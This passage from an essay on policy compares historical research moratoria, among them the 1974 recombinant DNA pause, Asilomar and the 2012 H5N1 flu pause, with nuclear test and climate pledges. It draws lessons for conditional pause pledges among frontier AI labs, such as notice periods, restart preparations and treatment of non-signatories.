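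The unconditional part of the promise was easily kept, but the conditional part doesn't seem to have changed what anyone else did. One reason may be that the extra ten points amounted to only about 1% of the world's emissions, so the United States had little to gain by triggering them. A lab would gain far more if its closest rival paused.

### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, so he postponed the experiment.

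In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The scientists acted out of their own concern, although nothing had gone wrong. They didn't make their restraint depend on anyone else's. The deferral was to last until researchers had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

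No one is known to have broken the moratorium, although nobody inspected laboratories. The field was small, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had to publish the result to get credit for it. Some of the materials also came from only a few places. Stanley Cohen, who had developed one of the main tools for carrying DNA into bacteria, asked laboratories that wanted it to agree not to do certain risky experiments.

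The pause ended after seven months. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, but that a few experiments would stay off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed rules for the scientists it funded.

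The rules came under strain once there was money to be made. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to isolate the gene for rat insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and started again. Herbert Boyer, a professor at the same university who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The scientists of 1974 had far less reason to cheat, though one breach doesn't show that the moratorium would have failed in a commercial field.

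### Bird flu, 2012 to 2013

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the new viruses could escape or that terrorists could copy them.

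On 20 January 2012, in response to the public outcry, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days to give governments and international organisations time to discuss the risks. The pause didn't depend on what other laboratories did, and the researchers set up no checks, although they led many of the laboratories able to do the work.

The 60-day pause was due to end on 20 March, but governments weren't ready, and the researchers continued it until 23 January 2013, just over a year after it began. They then said that work could resume in countries that had decided the conditions for it. Laboratories in the United States or with US funding were to wait until the US government had decided its conditions.

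The pause lasted six times as long as planned, but it seems to have hindered the researchers little, and both teams published their contested results during it. The researchers had decided for themselves what to pause and for how long, and their critics were not satisfied. In October 2014, after a series of accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the US government suspended new funding for experiments that could make flu and two related groups of dangerous viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. That pause lasted until December 2017, when officials had a process for reviewing each proposal.

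The two related groups were the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Unlike the researchers' own pause, this one was partly enforceable, because a laboratory that ignored it risked losing government funding.

### How the cases compare

| | Nuclear tests | EU climate offer | Gene splicing | Bird flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Three, with France outside | The EU on one side, dozens of countries on the other | Laboratories worldwide, in a small field | 39 researchers |
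| Condition on others | The other side doesn't test | Comparable pledges | None | None |
| Visibility of cheating | High in the air, low underground, very low for preparations | High, since pledges are public | Low until publication | Low until publication |
| At stake | Military power | About €33 billion extra in 2020 | Scientific credit, little money | Scientific credit and grants |
| Release condition | A fixed term, then nothing clear | Not applicable, as the larger cut never began | Hazards better understood or contained | 60 days, then national rules |
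| How long it held | 34 months | Never began | 7 months | 12 months |

The two pauses that ended in an orderly way had little money at stake and didn't depend on rivals, so they are weak evidence that a conditional pause would work among companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Frontier AI looks more like the nuclear case, with a few rivals who matter, enormous stakes and a lot of work that outsiders can't see.

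AI is also harder to pause than gene splicing was. A biologist gained nothing from a forbidden experiment that had to stay secret, but a lab can use a secretly trained model for its own research or sell it without explaining how it was trained.

A lab's threat to resume is more believable than Kennedy's was, at least early in a pause, because a lab can restart faster. The United States needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric testing, while OpenAI restarted its training within two weeks of stopping in September 2026.

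### What labs could copy

The 1963 test ban treaty suggests starting with what outsiders can already check, which for AI probably means the largest training runs. The drawbacks would be similar too. Labs would put more effort into smaller experiments and better algorithms, much as the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground, and the public might stop worrying once the most visible work had ended.

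A pledge should also cover preparations to restart. The Soviet Union got its test sites ready while it was still negotiating, and the United States openly continued its laboratory research. Labs could similarly use a pause to assemble data and code for a huge training run, ready to launch the day the pause ended. They could agree to give 60 days' notice before restarting and to treat preparations without notice as a breach. Eisenhower promised notice but didn't say how much, and the Soviet Union gave two days.

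A startup or a Chinese developer that never signed the pledge could play the role France did. If the pledge doesn't specify what happens in that case, any signatory that wants to leave has an excuse.

But a pledge that is too strict about breaches may collapse in its first week. Eisenhower's decision to tolerate Soviet tests in November 1958 did the United States very little harm and gained it almost three years without further Soviet tests. Labs could similarly give a signatory two weeks to explain or stop a suspicious training run before the others resume.

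The EU's experience shows the danger of vague conditions that the promising party interprets for itself. Anthropic's "significant lead" leaves as much room for interpretation as the EU's "comparable" did. But the EU's offer was better than most of the labs' in one way, because it included a cut that the EU would make alone. A lab could similarly promise to at most double the computing power of its largest training run each year, and to halt such runs if its four closest rivals halted theirs. It would then give something up from the first day, even if its rivals never reciprocated.

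Berg and his colleagues asked for the moratorium and an international meeting in the same letter. Scientists knew roughly when they would discuss the evidence, and they arrived with specific precautions to debate. The nuclear negotiators met hundreds of times without settling how many inspections would be enough. Labs that agreed to pause could first set a meeting date and decide what evidence each would have to bring.
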